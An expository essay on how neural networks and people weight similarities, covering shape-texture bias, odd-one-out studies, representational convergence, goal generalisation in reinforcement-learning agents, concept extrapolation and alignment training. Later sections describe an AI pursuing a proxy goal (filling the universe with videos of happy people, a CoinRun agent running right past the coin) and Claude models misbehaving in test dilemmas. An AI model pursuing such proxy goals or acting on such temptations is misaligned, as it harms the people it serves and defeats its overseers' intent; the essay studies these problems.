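Kim and colleagues' replacement test has 6,000 images that isolate either shape or texture, from 20 categories that people can recognise easily. Clocks, for example, have a distinctive shape, and strawberries a distinctive texture. For each image, a network scores 1 if the correct category is its first choice, 1/2 if it is its second, and so on. Its average score on the shape images is its shape sensitivity, and its average on the texture images is its texture sensitivity. Dividing texture sensitivity by the sum of the two gives 0.49 for ResNet-50, so it is almost equally sensitive to shape and texture. On the old conflict images, they put its texture preference at 0.77.

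They describe the new number as a preference too, but it measures how well a network recognises a clock by its shape and a strawberry by its texture. It doesn't measure what the network would do with a clock covered in strawberry skin, which the old images did test, though badly.

Other researchers disputed the evidence about reliance. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, argued that a fair comparison must remove equal amounts of useful information about shape and texture. Their measure starts from J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage done by an alteration is

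damage = 1 − J(altered images) / J(original images)

If J falls from 2 to 1.5, for example, the damage is 0.25. Jiang and colleagues blurred images to reduce texture and bent them to disrupt shape, then compared the two at levels that did similar damage. All five of their CNNs lost more accuracy from blurring, which suggests that they relied more on texture than on shape after all.

This reverses Burgert and colleagues' conclusion, but equal damage may not be the whole reason. Jiang and colleagues also used different alterations, and blurring affects shape as well as texture. In one representative setting, it reduced one of their two measures of shape to 57% of its original value. Their measure of damage also depends on image features they chose in advance, so they had to decide which similarities between images count before they could measure which ones a network relies on. If those features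 gave more weight to fine detail, the same blur would count as more damaging and be matched with stronger bending, which could change the result.

### Which one matters for a new case

In a new photograph of an ordinary cat, shape and texture lead to the same answer, so it doesn't matter which one a network relies on. It matters when a feature is missing or hard to see, as with a cat in fog, a line drawing or a colour slide that a clinic has scanned in grey. We can then use the suppression experiments to estimate how often the network will fail, provided the missing information is similar to what the researchers removed.

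A network's preference between shape and texture matters when both are clear but favour different categories. A sofa with a leopard-print cover is a realistic example. Removing the print would show whether the network can recognise a sofa without it, but not whether it would mistake the printed sofa for a leopard. Resemblance leaves such cases undecided until something fixes how much each feature counts, so we learn more about how a network extends a concept from its preference than from its ability to recognise an object without its texture. To measure preference, researchers need conflicts in which both features are easy to recognise, and they should vary the strength of each.

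Neither measurement shows which answer is correct. The sofa is still a sofa, because people chose its shape for sitting on and its cover for decoration. With medical images, as with venomous snakes, tests can settle which similarity should count for more. If a mole has the outline of a harmless one and the colour of a dangerous one, doctors can take a biopsy.

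## The odd one out of three objects: comparing human and network weightings

In the tests with cats and elephant skin, researchers chose two respects in advance, shape and texture, and measured how much each counted. Psychologists can also start with people's judgements and then work out which respects would explain them. In the *odd-one-out task*, a person looks at photographs of three objects and picks the one least like the other two, without being told what to compare.

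The third object provides a context for comparing the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk. People might pair them if the third object is a table, since both are food, but perhaps not if it is wine, since milk and wine have more in common. By collecting choices about many sets of three, researchers can find out how similar two objects seem across a wide range of contexts.

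THINGS, the standard collection of photographs, covers 1,854 objects. There are about 1.06 billion ways to choose three of them. Researchers have published 4.7 million human judgements, which cover less than half a percent of these combinations. To predict the rest, they need a model of what people are comparing.

### From choices to dimensions

The usual model gives each object a list of numbers, one for each dimension, none of them negative. The similarity of two objects, s(x, y), is the dot product of their lists: multiply their values on each dimension and add up the results. If someone sees x, y and z, the chance that they pick z as the odd one out depends on how similar the remaining pair is:

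P(z) = exp(s(x, y)) / (exp(s(x, y)) + exp(s(x, z)) + exp(s(y, z)))

A program starts with random numbers and adjusts them to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, while keeping most of the numbers at or near zero. Each object then has only a few properties, and a shared property can only make two objects more similar. People name the dimensions last, by looking at the objects with the highest values on each dimension and saying what they have in common.

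Take a lizard, a dog and a lettuce, and suppose that only two dimensions matter: being an animal and being green. The lizard has both properties, the dog only the first and the lettuce only the second. The table shows the predictions for two sets of weights. (In the fitted model, the weights are part of the objects' numbers, so a dimension with larger numbers counts for more.)

| Odd one out | Remaining pair | Chance if animal has weight 2 and green 1 | Chance if animal has weight 1 and green 2 |
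|---|---|---|---|
| Lettuce | lizard and dog | 67% | 24% |
| Dog | lizard and lettuce | 24% | 67% |
| Lizard | dog and lettuce | 9% | 9% |

With the first set of weights, the similarities of the three pairs are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by the total of 11.11 gives the chances in the third column.

One such choice is weak evidence of which similarities people use. The lizard and the dog also both have legs, so someone who rejects the lettuce may not have been thinking about animals. A dog, a goldfish and a chair would help to separate these explanations, because the dog is an animal like the goldfish but has legs like the chair. A large collection of choices includes many such combinations.

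The number of dimensions depends partly on the method. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, began with 150 and dropped any that seemed to apply to fewer than five objects, which left 68 for the human judgements. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists 66, including "metallic or artificial", "food-related", "circular or round" and "red". *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general method, which hides some of the similarities and chooses the number of dimensions that best predicts them.

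### People and VGG-16

Mahner and colleagues (2025) gave the same task to VGG-16, the image network that had classified the conflict images by texture most often. They showed it 24,102 photographs, 13 of each object, and recorded the activity of the 4,096 units in the layer just before its output. For each set of three photographs, they calculated the dot product of every pair's activity, treated the pair with the highest value as the most similar, and counted the remaining photograph as the network's odd one out. They fitted the same kind of model to the results from 20 million sets, which gave 70 dimensions.

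Two experts, who didn't know which dimensions came from people, labelled each dimension as visual (such as round or white), semantic (such as food or technology), a mixture, or unclear. Most of the human dimensions were semantic, while the network had a much larger share of visual and mixed dimensions. Four other networks also leaned towards visual dimensions, although CLIP, which had learned from captions, did so less strongly.

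Human and network similarities had an overall correlation of 0.55, though some individual dimensions correlated at up to 0.80. Mahner and colleagues used several standard techniques to check what the network's dimensions responded to, such as marking the parts of a photograph that affected a dimension most, or generating new images that scored highly on it. The results generally agreed with the labels people had given those dimensions.

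Comparing the photographs directly was less reassuring. People and the network both had a dimension that seemed to be about animals. The human dimension was consistently high for animals, but the network's was very low for some animals and high for some other things, such as cages and mesh. The network's string dimension was also high for objects that weren't like string, perhaps because they were thin and curved. Two dimensions whose best examples suggest the same name can therefore still extend to different things.

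The same choice can also have different causes. Given a green lizard, a green frog and a brown chair, someone who judges by whether things are animals and someone who judges by colour would both reject the chair. Given the lizard, a brown dog and a lettuce, the first would reject the lettuce and the second the dog. To find such cases, Mahner and colleagues removed one dimension at a time and recalculated the chance of each choice. People and the network, VGG-16, often made the same choice for different reasons. The dimension that mattered most was more often semantic for people, and visual or mixed for VGG-16.

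People chose an odd one out, while VGG-16 only processed photographs, and the researchers decided to treat a plain dot product as its judgement of similarity. The network might contain plenty of information about which things are animals, even if this calculation gives that information little weight.

### Reweighting a network's features

One way to check is to let the weights vary. In the simplest version, a researcher multiplies each unit's activity by a separate weight before comparing photographs, and chooses the weights that best predict people's choices. A more flexible version also mixes the units, so each new feature can be any weighted sum of the old ones. For a layer with 4,096 units, the first version has 4,096 adjustable weights and the second has almost 16.8 million.

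Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tried this with 20 networks, fitting the weights on some photographs and testing them on others. Each increase in flexibility made the predictions more accurate, and with full mixing, several networks came close to the best accuracy possible. Because people disagree, that limit is about 68%, which is how often the majority of the other 29 predicted a person's choice when 30 people judged the same 1,000 sets of three. The networks therefore contain much of the information people use, but weight it differently.

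This kind of reweighting leaves the network itself unchanged. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, used it as the first step of a method called *AligNet*, which retrains the network:

1. They reweighted the features of one large image network, the "teacher", to predict human choices on THINGS, including how uncertain people were.
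2. They used the teacher to sort photographs from ImageNet into clusters, then made new threesomes with two photographs from one cluster and one from another. The teacher estimated the chance of each answer.
3. They trained other networks, the "students", to give the same chances, with a penalty for moving too far from their original parameters.

The teacher let Muttenthaler and colleagues generate as many judgements as they needed from a limited amount of human data. To test the students, they collected new choices from 473 people. When the three objects came from broadly different categories, the original networks agreed with the majority of people between 36% and 57% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. After retraining, they agreed between 66% and 69% of the time. An individual person agreed with the majority of the others 62% of the time, so the retrained networks predicted the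 majority's choice better than a typical person did.

The improvement was smaller for fine distinctions within a category, where agreement went from 46–63% to 59–63%. This makes sense, since the threesomes generated from the clusters mainly taught broad distinctions. In one network, lizards had been close to some plants and fruits because of their colour, texture or background. Retraining moved them closer to other animals.

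The new similarities also helped with other tasks. In one test, the networks classified photographs after seeing a single labelled example of each category, and accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons. The retrained networks also did better when the training and test photographs showed different subgroups of a category, which is like learning "dog" from terriers and then being tested on greyhounds. On a collection of photographs that networks often misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

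These tests require a network to extend a concept, and agreement with people clearly helped. But people also supplied the category labels in many of these tests, so a network that weights similarities as people do has an advantage in predicting how they will label a photograph.

### Weights that change with the context

In all these models, each object has one fixed list of numbers. The third object can affect the choice, as with the tomato and the milk, because it adds two more pairs to compare, but it can't change how similar the first two are. Tversky thought that context changes the weights themselves, and Muttenthaler and colleagues list the lack of context as a limitation of their method.

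Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, added a fourth photograph as context and used it to calculate the weights. In simplified form, the similarity of x and y in context c is

s(x, y | c) = w₁(c)x₁y₁ + w₂(c)x₂y₂ + …

The full model also includes products of different features. It was up to 15% more accurate than a version with fixed weights, and taking context into account improved accuracy even for networks already trained with AligNet.

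In one example, the three photographs show a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. The cart photograph has an animal in common with the dog photograph and a vehicle in common with the canoe photograph. Without context, the model paired the cart with the canoe, leaving the dog as the odd one out. When the context was a deer, the model gave more weight to animals and left out the canoe, as people had done.

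The size of this improvement depends partly on how Born and colleagues obtained the human choices. In the original experiment, people saw a central photograph with eight others around it and picked the two most similar to the central one. The researchers then combined those two with one that hadn't been picked and labelled the unpicked one the odd one out. People had therefore been comparing everything with the deer, so a model that ignored the deer left out the comparison the task was based on. The result shows that a photograph can be used to select the right weights when people have used it as their standard of comparison, but it doesn't show how much an incidental third object changes those weights.

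A word can also supply the context for a comparison. In *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026), people chose the odd one out in a named respect, and models had to do the same. Models that combine vision and language differed substantially from people unless the researchers trained them on such choices. Goodman held that once we name the respect in which things are similar, the notion of similarity becomes superfluous. In this study the respect was named, but the models still had to learn how people compare things in that respect.

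### Models that learn from language

One might expect networks that learn from text to have more of the semantic dimensions that VGG-16 lacked. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a study in which Du and colleagues gave the odd-one-out task to a language model, ChatGPT-3.5, and to Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also handles images. Each model's choices produced 66 dimensions, many of them easy to interpret, and the resulting similarities were close to the human ones. But a language model's weights can differ from people's in the opposite direction to VGG-16's. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025), concepts taken from language models predicted people's choices fairly well but diverged from people on visual dimensions.

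Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, used photographs of rocks instead of familiar objects. They had several models rate the similarity of all 64,620 pairs of 360 rocks from 1 to 9, and turned the ratings into eight-dimensional maps. After rotating and stretching GPT-4o's map to fit the human one, they found correlations of about 0.93 for lightness, 0.91 for shininess and 0.86 for grain size, but only 0.32 for how red or green the rocks were. When they gave GPT-4o's map ten dimensions, the red-green correlation rose to 0.80, so the model had distinguished the hues but given them too little weight to show up in the eight-dimensional map.

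They then put each map into Nosofsky's exemplar model to predict how people who had learned ten categories of rock would classify 120 photographs. The table shows how much of the variation in people's answers each version explained. The second version added five dimensions, based on ratings of the rocks, and let the weights of all the dimensions vary.

| Source of the map | Fixed weights | Extra dimensions and adjustable weights |
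|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.5% | 92.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 86.0% | 91.8% |
| Human ratings | 83.5% | 92.1% |
| CLIP | 72.9% | 89.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 55.0% | 84.0% |

GPT-4o's similarity ratings predicted people's answers better than people's own ratings did, probably because the human data were sparse. Most pairs had only one or two ratings, so chance affected the human map a good deal. ResNet-50 was more than 34 percentage points behind GPT-4o with fixed weights, but less than 9 behind in the right-hand column, where the model had more dimensions and could adjust their weights.

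### When the best-fitting model is the wrong one

Adjustable weights make bad models look better, and they can also make different models look the same. Suppose one network gives a weight of 2 to being an animal and 1 to being green, while another gives them 1 and 2. If people's weights are 3 and 1, we can adjust both networks to match. They will then predict people's choices equally well, so their scores won't show the difference we wanted to measure.

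Avitan and Golan tested how serious this problem is by creating data for which they knew the right answer. They took one of their 20 networks, already reweighted to match people, and used it to generate artificial choices that were about as variable as human ones. They then fitted all 20 networks to these choices from scratch and checked whether the one that produced them ranked first. They repeated this with each network as the source.

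With a few thousand choices, the network that had produced the data came first less than 20% of the time. With 100,000 choices it came first less than half the time, and with 4.2 million, less than 80%. Adding ten more networks to the comparison lowered the last figure to around 70%. One version of CLIP often came first when another network had produced the data. Giving every network the same number of features didn't help. Allowing less adjustment made it easier to identify the source reliably, but the networks then predicted human choices less accurately.

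This is a problem for anyone who uses the network that best predicts people's choices to infer how people compare things. It is presumably worse with real data, because none of the candidates is a human brain. Avitan and Golan suggest choosing sets of three objects on which the models disagree, instead of collecting more random sets. These are conflict cases, like the lizard with the dog and the lettuce.

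### Whether networks agree with one another

If many different networks independently arrived at the same similarities, those similarities might reflect something about the world. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, named after Plato's idea of a single reality behind appearances. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) describes it as the view that networks become more alike as they grow, even if some learn from images and others from text, and that this suggests they are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

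Gröger and colleagues corrected the measures of agreement between networks for what would arise by chance. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that, after this correction, agreement about an object's nearest neighbours still grew with network size, but most of the growth disappeared in measures that compare all the similarities at once.

Two networks can agree about which objects are most alike and still disagree about how broader groups relate. Both might put dogs next to wolves and canoes next to kayaks, while only one puts dogs closer to fish than to canoes. They would then usually agree about a new case that closely resembles the training cases, but could disagree about one that doesn't. This fits Muttenthaler and colleagues' finding that their original networks had the most trouble with comparisons between broad categories. AligNet also brought the networks'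 similarities much closer to one another, so in that case the agreement came from training them all to follow the same human judgements.

The most detailed evidence for convergence comes from Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*. They broke down each of 162 image networks' object similarities into 50 dimensions, and scored every dimension by how well it matched its counterparts in the other networks. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match, the highest of the 8,100 scores was 0.54. People judged 80% of the most widely shared dimensions to be at least partly about the kind of object, such as animals or food, but could not interpret 78% of the least shared ones.

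This helps explain why VGG-16 seemed so visual. Networks share conceptual dimensions, but each also has many of its own, and these contributed about as much to its similarities as the shared ones did. The shared half of each network's dimensions predicted people's odd-one-out choices 42% of the time, compared with 37% for the other half. The difference is real, but both figures are much closer to guessing than to the 68% limit. Mahner and colleagues conclude that convergence is "far from complete".

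The researchers found no single feature of how people build networks that explained the shared dimensions. Size, accuracy, architecture and the amount of training data made no reliable difference. Among 25 networks that differed only in the task they were trained on, those trained to recognise objects and scenes shared the most, but all 25 shared less than is typical of the whole collection. The researchers acknowledge that the 162 networks were mostly built for tasks people find useful, so they may not be typical of all the ways a network could learn to see.

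### Shared weights and correct weights

Agreement between two networks, or between a network and people, is evidence that they weight similarities in much the same way, at least in the cases tested. It can also be evidence of where the weights came from. The networks with more shared dimensions were better at predicting the activity of nerve cells in monkeys' brains, and monkeys don't learn from labelled photographs. So the shared dimensions probably aren't just a product of human labels. They may reflect regularities in the visual world, or something useful that evolution and training both tend to produce.

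But the odd-one-out task, like the question of which country is most similar to Austria, has no right answer we could use to check these weights. Even when a question does have one, people can agree on a wrong answer, as they may when they group whales with fish, and a network trained to match them would make the same mistake. In the rock experiment, GPT-4o's map best predicted how people classified the photographs, including their mistakes. A geologist would want the weights that put the rocks in the right categories, and those may be different.

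*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a related objection to the Platonic hypothesis. Networks may agree because they have learned the same accidental correlation, and agreement alone doesn't determine what their dimensions represent. Philosophers call one version of this the *disjunction problem*. If a dimension is high for both animals and cages, we could say that it represents animals and is sometimes mistaken, or that it represents things that are either animals or cages and is never mistaken. If every network had that dimension, they would all give an empty cage a high value, so their agreement wouldn't show that the cage contained an animal.

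## Red crosses, lions and huskies: features that training never separates

When two features always occur together in training, a learner can go by either one without making a mistake. Suppose a program earns a reward for reaching a red cross, and in its training every red thing is a cross and every cross is red. It would earn the same reward by going to red things as by going to crosses. The difference appears only when the program has to choose between a blue cross and a red ring. "Green" and "grue" likewise fit the gemologist's notebook equally well, but grue is contrived, whereas colour and shape are both reasonable ways to judge similarity.

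*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a collection of chest X-rays in which many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a thin drain in their chest to treat it. A network trained on these images can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. It then does worse on untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

### Mazes with two objects

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when features that always appeared together in training later appear separately. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an *agent*, tries out actions and adjusts its parameters to earn more reward. Each agent moved through small mazes and earned a reward for reaching one kind of object, such as a red cross. Three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross,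 plus, diamond and ring) gave 12 possible goals, and Brown and Young trained one agent on each. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy on a different red or black object as a second goal. This added 96 agents, for a total of 108.

Brown and Young then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They added a new colour and two new shapes, so there were 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Every agent went through 100 mazes with each pair.

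The agents had earned rewards only for reaching a single object, so their choices between two objects could have been erratic. To find out, Brown and Young gave each object a score s for each agent, and assumed that the chance of the agent choosing A over B was

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(s(B) − s(A)))

If A's score is 1 higher than B's, for example, the agent should choose A 73% of the time. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. When near-ties were left out, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.7% of cases. This figure comes from a larger set of nearly 300 agents, many of which had trained with an unrewarded second object in the maze. So most agents had a fairly definite ranking of objects they had never seen in training, although their rewards didn't require one.

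Shape usually had more effect than colour. Being a cross had the strongest effect and being black the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were black too. The agent trained on red crosses went mainly for crosses, but the agent trained on red diamonds went mainly for red things, even though the two agents had the same kind of network and training and their goals differed only in shape.

Earlier training also had lasting effects. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still favoured blue things and diamonds much more than an agent trained only on red crosses. When the two goals shared a feature, as with red diamonds followed by red crosses, the agent became even more attracted to red, but was much less attracted to crosses than an agent trained only on red crosses.

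### Predicting choices from training history

A simplified version of Brown and Young's method shows how all these effects could arise. Each feature has a value, starting at 0, and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training raises the values of the goal's two features equally until the goal's value is 2, then stops.

| Training | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
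| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red cross, then blue diamond | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

After training on red diamonds, a red cross is already worth 1 because it is red. Training on red crosses adds only 1 more, split equally between red and cross, so cross ends at 0.5. The order of training matters only when the goals share a feature. Brown and Young observed the same pattern in the agents.

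Their full method lets some features gain value faster than others and training on one feature raise or lower the value of another. It has 57 parameters, fitted to the choices of all the agents together. We can use these to calculate a kernel K, which adds up the fitted similarities between each feature of one object and each feature of another. If all values start at 0, training on a goal g gives another object y a value of K(y, g)/K(g, g) times the goal's own value. The table applies this formula to two goals.

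| Training goal | Blue object of the same shape | Red plus |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 63% | 29% |
| Red diamond | 42% | 73% |

The method therefore reproduces the difference between the two agents. The blue cross is worth more than the red plus after training on red crosses, but the red plus is worth more than the blue diamond after training on red diamonds. The method doesn't explain why a cross should count about twice as much as redness, since Brown and Young inferred that ratio from the agents' behaviour.

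They also tested the method on training histories they hadn't used to fit it. Its error was 0.153, where 0 is a perfect prediction, compared with 0.368 for treating every outcome as equally likely. A version that used only the last stage of training had an error of 0.207, so the earlier stage mattered. A version that ignored the order of the stages had an error of 0.155, almost as good as the full method, so order accounts for little of the variation overall, though it can reverse particular choices.

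These were small networks in simple mazes, with only one training run for each history. If the results hold more widely, an agent's latest training cases aren't enough to predict how it will extend a goal, even if it has learned that goal perfectly.

### Lions, huskies and happy people

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher and co-founder of the company Aligned AI, has proposed keeping several extensions of a concept open instead of settling on one during training. A concept can break down when its features stop occurring together. He calls this *model splintering*, and calls the task of extending the concept past that point *concept extrapolation*. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a short introduction which Armstrong co-wrote, illustrates both with the concept of death. People once defined death as the heart stopping, because a stopped heart, permanent unconsciousness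 and decay of the brain always occurred together. Then surgeons learned to stop a patient's heart and restart it. An AI police officer using the old definition would arrest heart surgeons for killing patients who had recovered. The usual definition now refers to the brain, and would have to change again if doctors learned to rebuild brains.

*What is Aligned AI / Stuart Armstrong working on?* describes the company's first version of the problem. A network learns to tell lions from huskies, but every lion in its training photos is in a desert and every husky is in snow. Even if we consider only the animal and the background, four concepts fit all the training cases.

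| Photograph | By animal | By background | Lion if either matches | Lion only if both match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion in desert | lion | lion | lion | lion |
| Husky in snow | husky | husky | husky | husky |
| Lion in snow | lion | husky | lion | husky |
| Husky in desert | husky | lion | lion | husky |

Armstrong is mainly concerned with goals. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, he imagines training an AI on videos of happy people. The obvious danger is that the AI fills the universe with such videos. The goals "produce videos of happy people" and "make people happy" both fit the training data perfectly. He believes an AI with a good model of the world would find the second goal fairly easily, because human happiness explains the videos much better than, say, stock prices do, but he says he hasn't proved this.

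His proposal has two steps. The AI first generates several goals that fit the training data, and then either asks a person which one is right or acts on a cautious mixture of them. One mixture he suggests is to add the logarithms of the goals' scores. Suppose an AI has 100 units of resources, and each unit can make one person happy or produce 1,000 videos. If it simply adds people and videos, it will spend everything on videos. If it maximises

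log(happy people) + log(videos)

it will spend half on each, and end up with 50 happy people and 50,000 videos. Logarithms have this effect because they rise more and more slowly, so a large gain in one goal can't make up for losing nearly all of the other.

The mixture wastes half the resources if the videos are worthless, but it avoids the worst outcome. It works less well when the candidate goals oppose each other. Armstrong's interviewer, Daniel Filan, gives the example of someone who wants a high bank balance. One extension of that goal is to always want it high, and another is to want it low after a certain date. After that date, no balance satisfies both. Armstrong accepts that mixing doesn't really work for directly opposed goals, and describes the mixture as a placeholder for a better method.

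### Learning two concepts at once

Lee and colleagues' method, *DivDis*, generates candidates and then chooses between them. It trains a network with two or more outputs, called *heads*. Each head has to classify all the labelled training cases correctly. The heads' answers also have to be as close to statistically independent as possible on a second set of unlabelled images that includes new combinations of features.

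Making the heads disagree wouldn't be enough, because one head could go by the background and the other could give the opposite answer on every unlabelled image, and both would still be using the background. If their answers are independent, knowing one head's answer doesn't help to predict the other's. Suppose the four kinds of photograph in the table are equally common among the unlabelled images. When the animal head answers "lion", the background head answers "lion" half the time, the same as it does overall. No other pair of columns in the table is independent. For example, whenever "lion if either matches" gives "husky", so do all the others.

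The method then finds the images on which the heads disagree most. A person labels a few of them, and the method keeps the head that gets the most right. With lions and huskies, a single photograph of a lion in snow could be enough to choose between a head that uses the animal and one that uses the background.

Lee and colleagues tested this on photographs of birds, using a training set in which waterbirds always appeared against water and landbirds against land. They measured each method's accuracy on the combination of bird and background where it did worst. DivDis reached 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for a pair of ordinary networks trained separately. Using a person's labels to choose between the two ordinary networks raised accuracy only to 36.0%. Presumably both had learned to go by the background, so neither was a good choice. DivDis with 4 labels also did better than two other methods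 that used 128 labels to adjust a network after training.

In another test, each image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a vehicle. In training, zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks, and the correct label depended on the vehicle. On new combinations, three other methods did no better than guessing, while DivDis needed only one label to pick the better head and classified more than 75% of the images correctly.

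The results were weaker on photographs of celebrities' faces. DivDis scored 55.0% on the hardest group, whether or not the researchers could use information about the groups to choose its settings. The best rival scored 81.1% with that information and 40.6% without it. So DivDis's advantage is clearest when the features always appear together in training, or when nobody knows in advance which groups will be difficult.

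### The coin at the end of the level

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to an agent's goals in *CoinRun*, a simple platform game in which the agent has to avoid monsters and lava to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. They then moved the coin to random positions.

An agent with ordinary training kept going right. In one level it ran past the coin and jumped up and down against the right-hand wall. Aligned AI's algorithm explored 50 of the new levels without receiving any reward and produced two candidate goals, one for the coin and one for the right-hand side. One version of the agent pursued the average of the two. For another version, a person looked at one image for each goal and chose the correct goal. The researchers compared the agents on 50,000 new levels.

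| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves and jumps to the right at random | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| Average of the two goals | 65.4% |
| Goal chosen by a person | 71.7% |

An agent that ignores the coin will still often run into it, so the random agent provides a baseline. Ordinary training added less than 4 percentage points to the random agent's rate. Pursuing the average of the two goals added about 10, and having a person choose the goal added another 6. The last agent also went back for the coin in the level where the ordinary one got stuck, which is better evidence that its goal had changed. But it had trained for a while on the new levels and the ordinary agent hadn't, so practice may explain some of the difference. The algorithm is also proprietary, and Armstrong and colleagues don't explain how it arrived at those two goals.

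### Where the candidates come from

A person can choose only from the candidates an algorithm offers, so it matters how the algorithm finds them. Armstrong calls it "a human judgment of what features are important" that there seem to be just two in the lion and husky images. In AXRP he describes a set of images in which a 0 always has another 0 below it and a 1 always has another 1 below it. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. But a network could also use the upper left curve of the top 0, or any other piece of either digit, so hundreds of features would classify every training image correctly.

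The unlabelled images narrow down the candidates. If many of them show a 0 above a 1, the useful candidates are the top digit and the bottom digit. If the left and right halves of the digits vary separately instead, the algorithm will find different candidates. Lee and colleagues likewise say that their unlabelled images specify which differences between concepts matter most.

Goodman's question then applies to the choice of unlabelled images. Suppose all the lions in the training photographs are males with manes. The unlabelled photographs add lionesses, but still show every lion in a desert and every husky in snow. The algorithm could then separate manes from the other features, but it would have no reason to separate lions from deserts. A person would have to choose between two candidates that might both classify a husky in a desert as a lion.

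Even the right kind of unlabelled image may not help if the original description was poor. In an example from *What is a definition, how can it be extrapolated?*, someone who has learned to recognise dogs by their small size and black colour has to count black rocks as dogs and exclude white poodles. Seeing more rocks and poodles won't correct this unless the learner can go back to the original dogs and compare them in other respects.

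Some candidate extensions also have to be excluded without any evidence against them. When Filan asked about concepts that reverse at a certain date, Armstrong answered that an AI should ignore grue-like extensions unless something in a person's behaviour hints at the change. This is sensible, but it depends on already knowing which changes are relevant. He added that a concept sometimes has more than one good successor. "Temperature" now has an exact meaning in physics, but people still use it for how hot or cold something feels. To choose between these meanings, a person would need to know what the word was to be used for.

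### A sine curve and a polynomial

Numbers show the same problem more exactly than photographs. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, compared the sine curve with the polynomial

x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5,040 + x⁹/362,880

Between −π and π, the range they used for training, the two are nearly identical. Beyond it, they soon have almost nothing in common.

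| x | Sine | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| π/2 | 1 | 1.000 |
| π | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2π | 0 | 11.9 |
| 3π | 0 | 796 |

A network was trained on points from the sine curve and tested between π and 3π. When its input was x, its average error was 0.3% of the curve's typical size on the training range and 155.9% beyond it. When the same kind of network took sin x and cos x as inputs, its error was 0.3% on both ranges. Like the change of units that reversed a verdict in the two-feature model, this change of inputs did not affect the training error. The same change reduced the error of TabPFN, a pretrained model for tabular data, from 226.2% to 0.1%, although its parameters stayed the same.

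The comparison makes the second network look better than it is, because one of its inputs is the answer. Whoever chose those inputs had to know that the curve repeats. If the polynomial had been the true curve, the same predictions would have been wrong by 99.8%.

With exact measurements, we could in principle tell the two curves apart on the training range, because they differ slightly. Noise can make this impossible in practice. If n measurements have random errors of typical size σ, and the curves typically differ by ε, then no test can identify both curves correctly more often than

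Φ(√n × ε / 2σ)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Here ε is about 0.0015. With 100 measurements and σ = 0.1, the limit is 53%, hardly better than tossing a coin. Cross-validation, which tests a model on training data set aside for the purpose, can't get around this limit, because the data it sets aside come from the same range.

A measurement outside that range is far more useful. At 1.5π the curves differ by 0.56, so a single measurement with the same noise would identify the right one more than 99% of the time. A photograph of a lion in snow distinguishes between two candidates in the same way. In both cases, though, someone must already have thought of the two candidates to know which test to choose.

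### Alignment training in unfamiliar situations

Developers of language models face this problem when they try to teach good behaviour. A model that behaves well in its training examples may have learned to behave well in general, or only in situations like those examples. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues compared several kinds of training on older versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model. They tested the models on fictional dilemmas in which the model itself could misbehave, and separately audited its behaviour.

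Training directly on cases like the test improved the test scores but not the audit results. The models had apparently learned something that fitted the training cases and the test but didn't extend much further. Training a model to advise people about their own ethical dilemmas worked better, reducing its misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though giving advice looks quite unlike facing temptation oneself. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why) and on stories about AIs behaving well also helped.

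If the models had extended good behaviour by surface resemblance, the cases most like the test should have been the best training. The opposite happened, possibly because the advice and the documents included reasons. The same reason can apply to two dilemmas that differ in setting, characters and stakes, so training on reasons may have led the models to give more weight to a way in which the unfamiliar cases really were similar to the training cases. The experiments don't establish that this happened inside the models, and such success is far from routine. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in December 2026, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.
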